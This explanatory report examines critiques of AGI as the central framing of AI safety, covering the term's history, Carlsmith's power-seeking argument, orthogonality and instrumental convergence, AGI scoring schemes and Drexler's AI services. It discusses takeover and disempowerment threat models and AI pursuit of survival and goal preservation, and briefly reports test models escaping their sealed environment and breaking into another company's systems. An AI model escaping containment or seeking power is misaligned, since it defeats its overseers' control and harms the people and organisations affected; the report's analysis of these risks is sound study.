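# Critiques of human-like AGI as the central framing of AI safety

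## What AGI means and how it came to frame AI safety

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine that can do most or all of the intellectual work humans can do. Definitions differ on how much of that work the machine must do and how well. AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing serious harm from AI. A large part of the field adopts what this report calls the AGI framing, which treats the arrival of AGI as the central event and making AGI safe as the central task. Some critics think AGI makes no sense as a target. Others think it directs attention to the wrong dangers or mostly serves the companies building the technology. Defenders reply that the danger doesn't depend on the term "AGI".

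The term "AGI" tends to blur several ideas. Generality is how many kinds of task a system can handle. "Human-level" means that a system performs as well as people do, and "human-like" means that it resembles people in how it thinks, what it wants or how it acts. A system can have either of the first two qualities without the other, and without being much like a person. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, as Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, while the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate.

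### From Good's machine to the AGI companies

People worried about machines taking control before the term "AGI" existed. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early arguments). I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked on Turing's wartime codebreaking team, argued in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a good enough machine could design a better one, that the outcome might be utopia or human extermination, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

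In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo prints that condition, but quotations often omit it, as does the one in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. The same collection includes Good's claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, and the forecast that it would more probably than not exist within the twentieth century. The forecast was wrong, but Good's account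 already contains much of the later field's thinking, in which a single event occurs and the outcome then depends on whether the machine serves people.

The name came from researchers unhappy with the state of AI. In the 1990s money and respect for the field had dried up, and most of the remaining work went into narrow programs. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on technology and security. It referred to systems that could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation, though they need not copy the brain. Ben Goertzel, who did the most to spread the term, gives a separate origin for it in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* Around 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Goertzel asked friends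 for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel liked the echo of the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests aim to measure, but doubted that the words were exact, because no real system is ever totally general and nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence is. Goertzel also told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point".

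Meanwhile a small group had organised around Good's intelligence explosion. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the aim of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from that event. This kind of worry and the ambition to build AGI were both present at the Singularity Summit, a conference near San Francisco, in August 2010. There Demis Hassabis gave a talk on building AGI and showed the name DeepMind in public for the first time. According to Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis's real aim was to reach Peter Thiel, the investor who funded the conference, and Thiel went on to supply £1.4 million of the company's first £2 million. DeepMind, which Legg co-founded, had the mission to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else.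 Hassabis planned to do this by borrowing the brain's broad methods of processing information, which would make the system like humans in method, if not in motive. Google bought the company in January 2014 for $600 million. An anonymous source told Hodson that the two companies had also signed an agreement putting any core AGI technology under an ethics board.

Later that year the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the best-known statement of the danger. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) quotes the book's conclusion that "a plausible default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe".

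OpenAI followed in December 2015, as a non-profit. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) pledged to advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". The founders expected that AI would, in the extreme case, reach human performance on "virtually every intellectual task", but that nobody could predict when. They wrote that it would then be important to have a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest, and they hoped OpenAI would become that institution. The announcement used the term "human-level AI". OpenAI's later charter changed the measure from intellectual tasks to paid work, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition that Hanna and Bender (2025) quote in *The Myth of AGI*. Google DeepMind still presents AGI as the likely driver of "one of the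 greatest transformations in history".

By late 2026 the debate about AGI concerned existing systems. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Astra works inside ordinary software and can lay out a circuit board, build a 3D city scene or draft a tax return. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test setup and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Its results were uneven, however, and it scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work.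 Within days of the launch OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, a stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. There was also cause for concern, because in July OpenAI had disclosed that models under test had escaped their sealed environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. When asked whether the launch was a formal declaration of AGI, Brockman called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in remarks that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

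### The standard safety argument

In its shortest form the argument is that a very capable system pursues a goal, the goal differs from what people want, and people cannot correct it. The most careful long version comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which has six steps, each conditional on the ones before it:

1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power (research, strategy, engineering and persuasion are the examples), that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and that represent accurately what gaining power over people would do for those plans.
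2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, causing damage on the order of a trillion dollars or more.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
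6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Step 1 of Carlsmith's six-step argument uses human performance as a benchmark, but only for "some set of tasks". None of the six steps mentions generality or likeness to humans. From step 2 onward, people appear only as those who build the systems and then lose power to them. In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of all six coming true at about 5%. He raised it to more than 10% a year later, but called these numbers subjective and unstable.

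Carlsmith's argument may still depend indirectly on generality. A system that was brilliant at persuasion and hopeless at everything else would have trouble getting to step 5, and Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that the background picture (building agents much more intelligent than humans is "playing with fire") perhaps needs a fuller automation of human abilities than step 1 demands. Other versions of the argument assume more. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) stipulates that its AGI can disempower humanity, and so assumes much of what Carlsmith tries to argue for. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of claims. In the most common pessimistic chain, from 12 speakers, AI becomes "vastly more capable" and pursues goals at odds with human welfare, with no mention of the human level. In another, from four speakers, AI "quickly reaches and surpasses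 human-level intelligence" and people can then no longer control it. The human level in that chain is a point AI passes as it improves, much as it was for Good.

### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

The usual argument for expecting a capable system to have bad goals or seek power rests on two theses that Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*.

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve any goal. An AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the digits of pi or making paperclips, however intelligent it was. The thesis concerns what is possible, not what engineers are likely to build, though Bostrom does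 think simple goals like these would be easier to build in than human-like values.

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is one, because an agent can do more for its final goal if it continues to exist. Others are keeping the final goal unchanged and acquiring knowledge, technology and resources. Even a modest goal can lead an agent to keep using resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips, for example, could keep rechecking that it has made 32, as long as checking doesn't sacrifice anything else it cares about. Bostrom notes exceptions, such as when resources would take more to acquire than they return or when rivals already hold them.

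Together, the theses imply that an intelligent system won't necessarily behave well, and that even a harmless-sounding goal can bring it into conflict with people. Both arguments rest on machines being unlike people, and Bostrom's paper opens with a warning against attributing human motives to machines.

The weak joint is the step from "power would be useful" to "the agent will take it". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals and denies that a bank robbery follows, since a person also values fairness and other people's welfare. The safety argument needs something much stronger than useful power: agents likely to pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad finds no argument that establishes this, and doubts that modern systems will misread their goals so badly. Asked to imagine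 being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused to give everyone tumours for the sake of research. That is thin evidence, since a model that gives the right answer in conversation has shown only that it knows the right answer, and step 4 is about what deployed systems do. The objection to the inference doesn't need it, though. (It is also likeness to humans, in the form of many competing values, that does the reassuring in Thorstad's reply. A single-minded paperclip maker would have no scruples to set against the robbery.)

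Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. Tarsney models agents that maximise expected utility, draws their final goals at random to represent our ignorance of them, and asks which options most of them would prefer. In this model, power is a convergent goal. But an agent's options often cannot be ranked by how much power they give without knowing what the agent wants, and in those cases convergence cannot predict its choice. Convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which are the machines that worried Good and Bostrom.

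### Four charges against the framing

Critics of the AGI framing tend to make several complaints at once. These complaints need to be assessed separately, because any of them could be right even if the others are wrong.

One complaint is that AGI is an incoherent target. Hanna and Bender write that AGI "famously lacks a precise meaning" and that its definitions shift to suit whoever is raising money. The AGI Society, which is sympathetic to the idea, agrees that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists, despite decades of proposals and some formal measures of intelligence. But vagueness alone doesn't prove incoherence, since adulthood is a coherent concept even though nobody can name the day a child becomes an adult. To prove incoherence, a critic has to show that "general" or "human-level" refers to nothing that can be measured even roughly.

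A critic can also accept that AGI is a clear enough idea but argue that it misdescribes the danger, because serious harm could come from narrow systems, from many systems acting together, or from people using obedient ones. This objection is much weaker against Carlsmith's six steps, which do not involve AGI, than against the picture of a single machine that suddenly reaches human-level intelligence.

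The third charge is that the framing skews how people and institutions divide their attention among risks, which could be true even if every step of the safety argument were sound. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the large AI companies, argued in 2025 that talk of AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems already affect the people they govern. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate impact of data centres, reasoning that people won't organise themselves to solve climate change anyway and that AGI has a better chance of solving it. This example shows one person using AGI to dismiss a present harm, but finding out whether concern about AGI generally draws attention away from present harms would require measurement.

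A final criticism is that the framing favours those who build the technology. AI Now, which calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", says that if AGI always seems close, investors have a reason to keep paying for more computing power, which a handful of companies control. It adds that warnings of extinction can also help these companies by making their products look all-powerful. OpenAI's 2015 announcement shows how easily the reasoning moves from a dangerous technology to the need for a well-meaning leader, and then to OpenAI as that leader. The danger may still be real, since a belief can be both profitable and true. But the criticism doesn't depend on the danger being imaginary, because if AGI is as powerful as its builders expect, it matters even more that they appointed themselves.

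## Scoring AGI: is human-level general intelligence a coherent target?

The most direct reply to the charge that AGI means nothing is to define it precisely enough to measure, as *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to do. Its 33 authors include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the psychologist Kevin McGrew, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long doubted that language models are intelligent. The paper defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the range of its mental skills and how good it is at them. This standard is human-level in performance. It leaves out earning power, because the iPhone earned billions without being intelligent.

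### Ten abilities and one number

The method comes from intelligence testing. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, especially similar ones. For over a century psychologists have inferred the abilities behind these results using factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together. The leading synthesis of this work, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, has three levels. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes them as a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. McGrew's version has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones and built ten domains from the rest.

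Each domain counts for 10% of the total score, and each narrow ability counts for a fixed share of its domain's 10%. A grader tests the model on tasks like those below and judges whether it can do them.

| Ability (10% each) | A typical task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
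| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
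| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy text or do simple sums quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Because there is no official set of questions, it is harder for a company to train its model on the answers, but two graders can reach different totals, as Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

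GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. Developers compensate for the lack of memory by putting everything relevant into the model's context window (the text it can take into account at once) or by giving it a database to search. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a false impression of generality. In October 2025, they thought a model was unlikely to score 100% within a year.

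Psychologists derived CHC from the ways people differ from one another, so the headings borrowed from it may not suit a machine. An employer who tests whether a person can do calculus needn't also test whether they can remember a new colleague's name until the next day, because anyone who can do calculus can do that too. With GPT-5, the employer would have to test both. The ten headings still work as a checklist of things people can do, but that doesn't show that they are the components of intelligence.

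### What the average hides

A system that scores 60 out of 100 on each of the ten abilities has the same average as one that scores 100 on six and 0 on four.

The even system is worse than a well-educated adult at everything. It would be bad at both ordinary work and plotting, and most of the harm it did would come from people trusting it with work it couldn't do. The dangers of the lopsided system depend on which six abilities it has. With knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory and retrieval, it could help someone plan an attack in a single session, but with no long-term memory storage it would struggle to pursue a scheme of its own for months. If it instead had knowledge, vision, hearing, speed and both kinds of long-term memory, but no reasoning at all, it couldn't plot anything. It would still be an excellent tool for a government that wanted to watch its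 population.

An average lets strength in one ability offset weakness in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, describes a system with 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage, which still gets nine points from the two abilities, and doubts that anyone would call a system with no lasting memory generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the arithmetic mean. One familiar alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. It would leave the even system at 60 and drop the lopsided one to 0. But it would also give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a 0, which is hard to accept when GPT-5 is so much more capable. Choosing a formula requires a judgment about how far one ability can make up for another, and the test results can't settle that.

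Hendrycks and colleagues recognize much of this. They warn that a system could score 90% and still have "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. They also distinguish the score from the danger, listing several kinds of AI that could come before or after AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic, one that can run cyberattacks on power grids and one that can sustain itself and defend its existence. The total would be a poor warning of any of these because it stops rising at the level of a well-educated adult. A system that outdoes every living mathematician earns the same ten points for mathematics as one that is only good at it.

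The score also measures little of a system's agency, meaning its pursuit of a goal over many steps, since planning accounts for only 1% of the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of rival AGI definitions, approves of the fixed list because it stops people from claiming AGI on the basis of abilities they selected themselves. But it finds that the definition covers breadth across subjects without requiring a system to cope with unfamiliar conditions, and that it leaves out autonomous agency. Carlsmith's argument starts from systems that make and carry out plans, so a machine that only answered questions might score close to 100% without being the kind of system Carlsmith worries about.

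### A definition without people in it

Perhaps the trouble lies in using people as the standard. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter tried to do without them in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned that into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

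The agent, $\pi$, is any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. An environment, $\mu$, responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number measuring how well the agent is doing. Chess and guessing coin tosses are both environments. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the expected total reward of agent $\pi$ in environment $\mu$.

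$K(\mu)$ measures the environment's complexity as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. Each extra bit halves the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. The agent's universal intelligence, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the sum ($\sum$) of these weighted rewards over every environment in $E$.

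Legg and Hutter couldn't weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many of them, so they gave simpler ones more weight. This also rewards agents that prefer simple explanations, as IQ tests do. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

The results are often sensible. Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess computer, gets a very low score because it can do nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. It is less clear how people would score. Legg and Hutter suspected that they might not do well, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling signals from human senses.

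No program can calculate $K$ exactly, so nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ either. Legg and Joel Veness later called the measure "only a theoretical definition" in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and looked for a practical substitute. But being impossible to calculate doesn't make the measure incoherent. Legg and Hutter point out that mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind. That definition is a good one even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity.

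### The reference machine

A more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the "reference machine" that runs it. Legg and Hutter thought this hardly mattered. A translator can convert programs for one machine into programs for another, so changing machines adds at most the translator's length to any program.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the choice of machine matters a great deal. Making an environment's shortest program only twenty bits longer cuts the environment's weight by a factor of about a million, and a suitable choice of machine can put almost all the weight on one peculiar environment. In one of their examples, the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", where it gets the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", where it gets nothing. If this environment has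 99.9% of the weight, an agent scores above 0.999 if its first action leads to heaven and below 0.001 if it leads to hell, however cleverly it acts afterwards.

Leike and Hutter used constructions of this kind to prove two general results. The agent with the highest possible score on one reference machine can come as close as you like to the lowest possible score on another. And any computable behavior, including doing nothing, gets nearly the highest possible score on some reference machine.

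These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter would exclude them as unnatural, but it is hard to say which machine is natural. Legg and Hutter had suggested choosing the one with the fewest internal states, according to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), but nobody has shown that this is the right choice. Another researcher tried to weight all machines by how easily they simulate one another, but no stable set of weights exists. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine leaves open which machine should be the standard.

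This shows that the formula can rank agents only after somebody has decided how much each kind of environment matters, and that the decision isn't a mathematical one. Hendrycks and colleagues made a similar decision when they gave speed as much weight as reasoning. I don't think this shows that "general" means nothing.

### No free lunch

Some critics cite a stronger result, the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, the theorem is that all methods of solving problems do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. For example, suppose a program is given the digits 0 and 0 and has to predict whether the next digit is 0 or 1. If all three-digit sequences of 0s and 1s are equally likely, then 000 is as likely as 001, and a program that looks for patterns does no better than one that ignores them.

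The reply is that real problems aren't a uniform sample of all possible ones. A chemical reaction that worked on Monday, for example, will usually work on Tuesday. A program that extrapolates from past patterns therefore does well, and the cases where it fails are mostly ones that nobody meets. Legg and Hutter build in this assumption by giving more weight to environments with short descriptions. The theorem rules out a method that is best at every conceivable problem, but it is compatible with a machine that is better than people at everything they care about.

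The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports a public quarrel in December 2025 in which the theorem came up again. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people are highly specialised and that their generality is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, at which "we suck" because human memory is too small to search through enough moves. Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that the brain, like a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that creatures evolved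 for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

Neither standard is much use here. With unlimited time and memory, a laptop can also compute anything computable, so Hassabis's test doesn't distinguish a person from a laptop. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran adds, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that a universal machine can imitate any other machine but usually much more slowly, and acting intelligently presumably includes acting in time. LeCun's standard is too strict, since nearly all possible functions have no pattern, and being unable to learn those is hardly a limitation. The relevant measure of a system, for both work and safety, is how many of the tasks that arise in practice it can handle.

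LeCun also dismisses warnings about superintelligence because, he argues, being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate. He may be right, but his claim that human intelligence is specialised doesn't support that argument. A machine could be as specialised as he thinks people are and still outdo them at strategy, engineering and persuasion.

### Learning speed as a substitute

In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors proposed a replacement for AGI in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). The paper rejects all seven definitions of AGI it examines. It calls the ten-ability definition inconsistent for describing human cognition as general when it isn't. It calls Legg and Hutter's definition unachievable because no finite system could do well in every computable environment, and OpenAI's charter definition impossible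 to assess because the list of economically valuable tasks never stops growing.

Their own target, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They expect specialised systems to reach this target, since a system with limited resources does better by concentrating them on a few tasks. Their example is AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins.

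Measuring how fast a system learns is an improvement on a checklist, but it brings back the problem of weights, because someone has to choose what the system should learn. Goldfeder and colleagues rely on "utility" to pick out the tasks worth learning, but leave the term for others to define. Their charge of inconsistency is largely about the word "general", which people don't usually take to mean unlimited. Patients know, for example, that a general practitioner can't treat every conceivable disease. They answer that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, and that this one has led people to aim at imitating humans. That is a fair complaint about human-like AI, but a human-level standard doesn't require imitation.

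They also allow that a broad system might match the specialists if it had specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. From the outside, that is a general system. The new target should worry a safety researcher at least as much as the old one did, because a machine that could quickly learn to beat people at anything they do would soon have every ability mentioned in Carlsmith's first step.

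### Has it already arrived?

In the same month, four academics at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that AGI already exists. They point out that people call one another intelligent without expecting anyone to know everything and without looking inside anyone's head. Johnson's account of the argument, written for the university, lists three tiers of evidence: basic literacy and adequate conversation; expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem-solving; and revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think that language models have passed the first two tiers and that few humans ever reach the third. They admit that there is no "bright line" for general intelligence, but think that people can recognise clear cases without one.

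Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that this confuses test results with real-world flexibility, which was the original point of the term. They also argue that the same answer can come from very different processes. People and models often agreed when rating the reliability of news sources, but where the evidence was thin, people tended to hold back while the models gave confident ratings. This is the most useful part of the reply, because it predicts where a model that passes the test will fail outside it. Other parts have dated. The economic evidence comes from studies of weaker systems, and they play down AI's mathematical results as recombinations of known techniques applied to sometimes obscure problems, which is harder to say of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

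Philosophers who commented at Daily Nous found other gaps. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define AGI by the cognitive tasks humans can do, but then call it anthropocentric to require the ones that involve a body. Tim Maudlin objected that a big enough look-up table could give all the right answers without any intelligence. This is a good objection to inferring a mind from behaviour, but it matters less for safety, since working instructions for a weapon are just as dangerous if they come from a table. Will Conner's objection bears more directly on the danger. Chen and colleagues say that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, and compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. If they are right, AGI could arrive without producing the goal-directed agent of the standard safety argument.

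At the other extreme, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) holds that AGI is impossible because it would require modelling systems that mathematics can't adequately model. This argument is weak because it assumes that engineers need such a model. Engineers succeeded with language models even though, as Bergen, one of the four San Diego academics, says, "we do not understand why we were successful". The essay's warning against treating higher benchmark scores as steps towards general intelligence is more convincing.

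The argument intensified after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and Greg Brockman said he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society noted that neither gave a definition or a test. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) took Brockman's "AGI era" as a historical claim, like dating the smartphone era from a phone that lacked most later features, and settled on the term "proto-AGI". Hassabis had called existing systems "nowhere near" AGI in January (Fortune, 2026), and at Google's developer conference later in the year he thought it was possible within five years, according to The Decoder. Because the term has so many meanings, people can agree that AGI is close without agreeing on what it is, which is part of what other critics call an "illusion of consensus".

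### Uneven abilities

Astra's results help explain why observers disagreed so widely about it. Wu Jiangfeng (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When has AGI really arrived?"), compares Astra's near-perfect result on the hardest FrontierMath problems with its scores of 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles ordinary office procedures. Wu's explanation is that Astra does best when the rules are clear and someone can check the answer, and often fails when the process is long and the goal is vague.

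Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar environments, depend heavily on the set-up. Astra came close to a perfect score only when OpenAI's own software preserved its reasoning between requests. Wu regards the lower score, from the standard set-up, as closer to a measure of the model, and the higher one as a measure of the whole system built around it. Both results are real, and people will use the whole system, but carrying earlier reasoning forward is a good example of what Hendrycks and colleagues call a contortion. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article from the Chinese business site Huxiu, adds that Astra invented its own notation for these environments, with an efficiency above the human median, but lost the notation when the task ended. Long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero, still looked like a gap. ARC Prize, which runs the test, said it did not claim Astra was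 AGI.

Reliability is uneven as well. Huxiu reports that Astra could work alone on tasks for about 12 hours if a 50% success rate was enough, but for only 70 minutes if 80% was required. The same article describes an AI that ran a small San Francisco shop by itself, fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without question and lost $62,000 in four months. Huxiu concludes that disagreement over whether AGI has arrived proves it hasn't, since nobody would argue about the real thing. That doesn't follow, because people would also keep arguing if the term were too vague to settle the matter.

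### A direction without a finishing line

Some comparisons don't depend on how the abilities are weighted. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and better on seven, so it comes out ahead under any weighting. To that extent, "more general" has a clear meaning. But such comparisons need a limited list of tasks. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent beats another in this way across all computable environments, because for any agent, some environment rewards it and punishes its rival. Even with a limited list, many pairs have no clear winner, such as the even system and the lopsided one that both average 60.

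AGI is still a usable concept despite being vague, because people can say what they want a machine to do, test it, and often tell whether a new system has come closer. But the vagueness undermines AGI's use as a threshold for announcing a new era, triggering safety measures, or settling rights under a contract, as OpenAI and Microsoft once arranged.

A defender could answer that the law often draws arbitrary lines, such as an age of majority of 18. That line works well enough because the abilities that matter in an adult develop at roughly the same time, whereas the abilities of AI systems have developed unevenly. Astra could solve research-level mathematics problems before it could reliably do routine office work, and a line based on its overall level would come too late for some dangers and too early for others. Safety rules can avoid this problem by referring to particular abilities, such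 as designing a pathogen or breaking into a power grid. Avoiding it is harder under the AGI framing, which treats crossing a single line as the central event.

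## Drexler's AI services: does the danger need a single human-like agent?

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a future in which AI does everything people can do, and does it better, without anyone having built a general-purpose agent. Many programs, each with a limited job, together provide this ability. Drexler called them comprehensive AI services. Describing AGI as a threshold, by contrast, suggests that a single machine will cross it. If Drexler is right, safety researchers have spent much of their effort on a kind of machine that nobody needs to build.

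### General ability without a general agent

In a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation program, for example, takes in one text, produces another, and then stops. It might translate better if it knew more physics, history and psychology than any person, but it still wouldn't need to plan beyond the end of the document.

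Drexler also separates learning from competence, which usually come together in people. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for knowing what to do. An engineer who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve engineering problems. Software can work the same way, because developers can train a program, freeze it and release copies. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for storing new memories, but on Drexler's view this limitation can make a program safer, since a program that doesn't change is easier to test.

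A collection of such programs isn't general, because someone will eventually want a task done that none of them does. Drexler answers that making a new service is also a task. Some programs can work out what the client wants, others can design, train and test a system that does it, and others can monitor the system in use. Once programs can do all of this, they can make a new service whenever someone requests a new task, so the collection is as general as an AGI would be.

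The same reasoning covers AI research. If AI will eventually be able to do every task people do, it will be able to do the parts of AI research that people still do, such as inventing training methods, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of these jobs requires competence at everything, and each produces something the others can use. A better training method improves the program that searches for network designs, which then finds a design that improves the program for chips. Good's intelligence explosion could happen this way without any machine rewriting itself, though the process could also produce self-improving agents. The argument's first premise assumes a lot, and the argument gives no date.

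According to Drexler, many people in AI safety assumed that the whole collection of services could still amount to one enormous agent. They had in mind a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions of consistency acts as if maximising the expected value of a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. But these conditions are easy to meet. A program that acts only once meets them without needing any long-term goals, since one choice can't conflict with any other, and so does a program that never acts.

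A group of rational agents does not need to have a utility function of its own. For example, two pricing programs, each built to maximise one shop's profit, may undercut each other until neither shop makes any money, which no agent that wanted profits for both shops would choose. Drexler wants to exploit this lack of unity by having some services propose plans and others look for faults in them.

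### Building a factory with services

Drexler applies the scheme to engineering design. To see how the parts would fit together, suppose a company wants a factory that makes 10,000 batteries a day.

1. A conversational program discusses the project with the managers and records what they want, including the site, the budget and the opening date.
2. A second program turns this into technical requirements, such as floor loads, power supply and limits on emissions.
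3. A design program produces thousands of layouts, and a simulator scores them against the requirements. The best ones go back for another round.
4. Checking programs look for faults in the surviving layouts. One looks for fire risks, another for missing costs, and a third predicts what workers and neighbours would object to.
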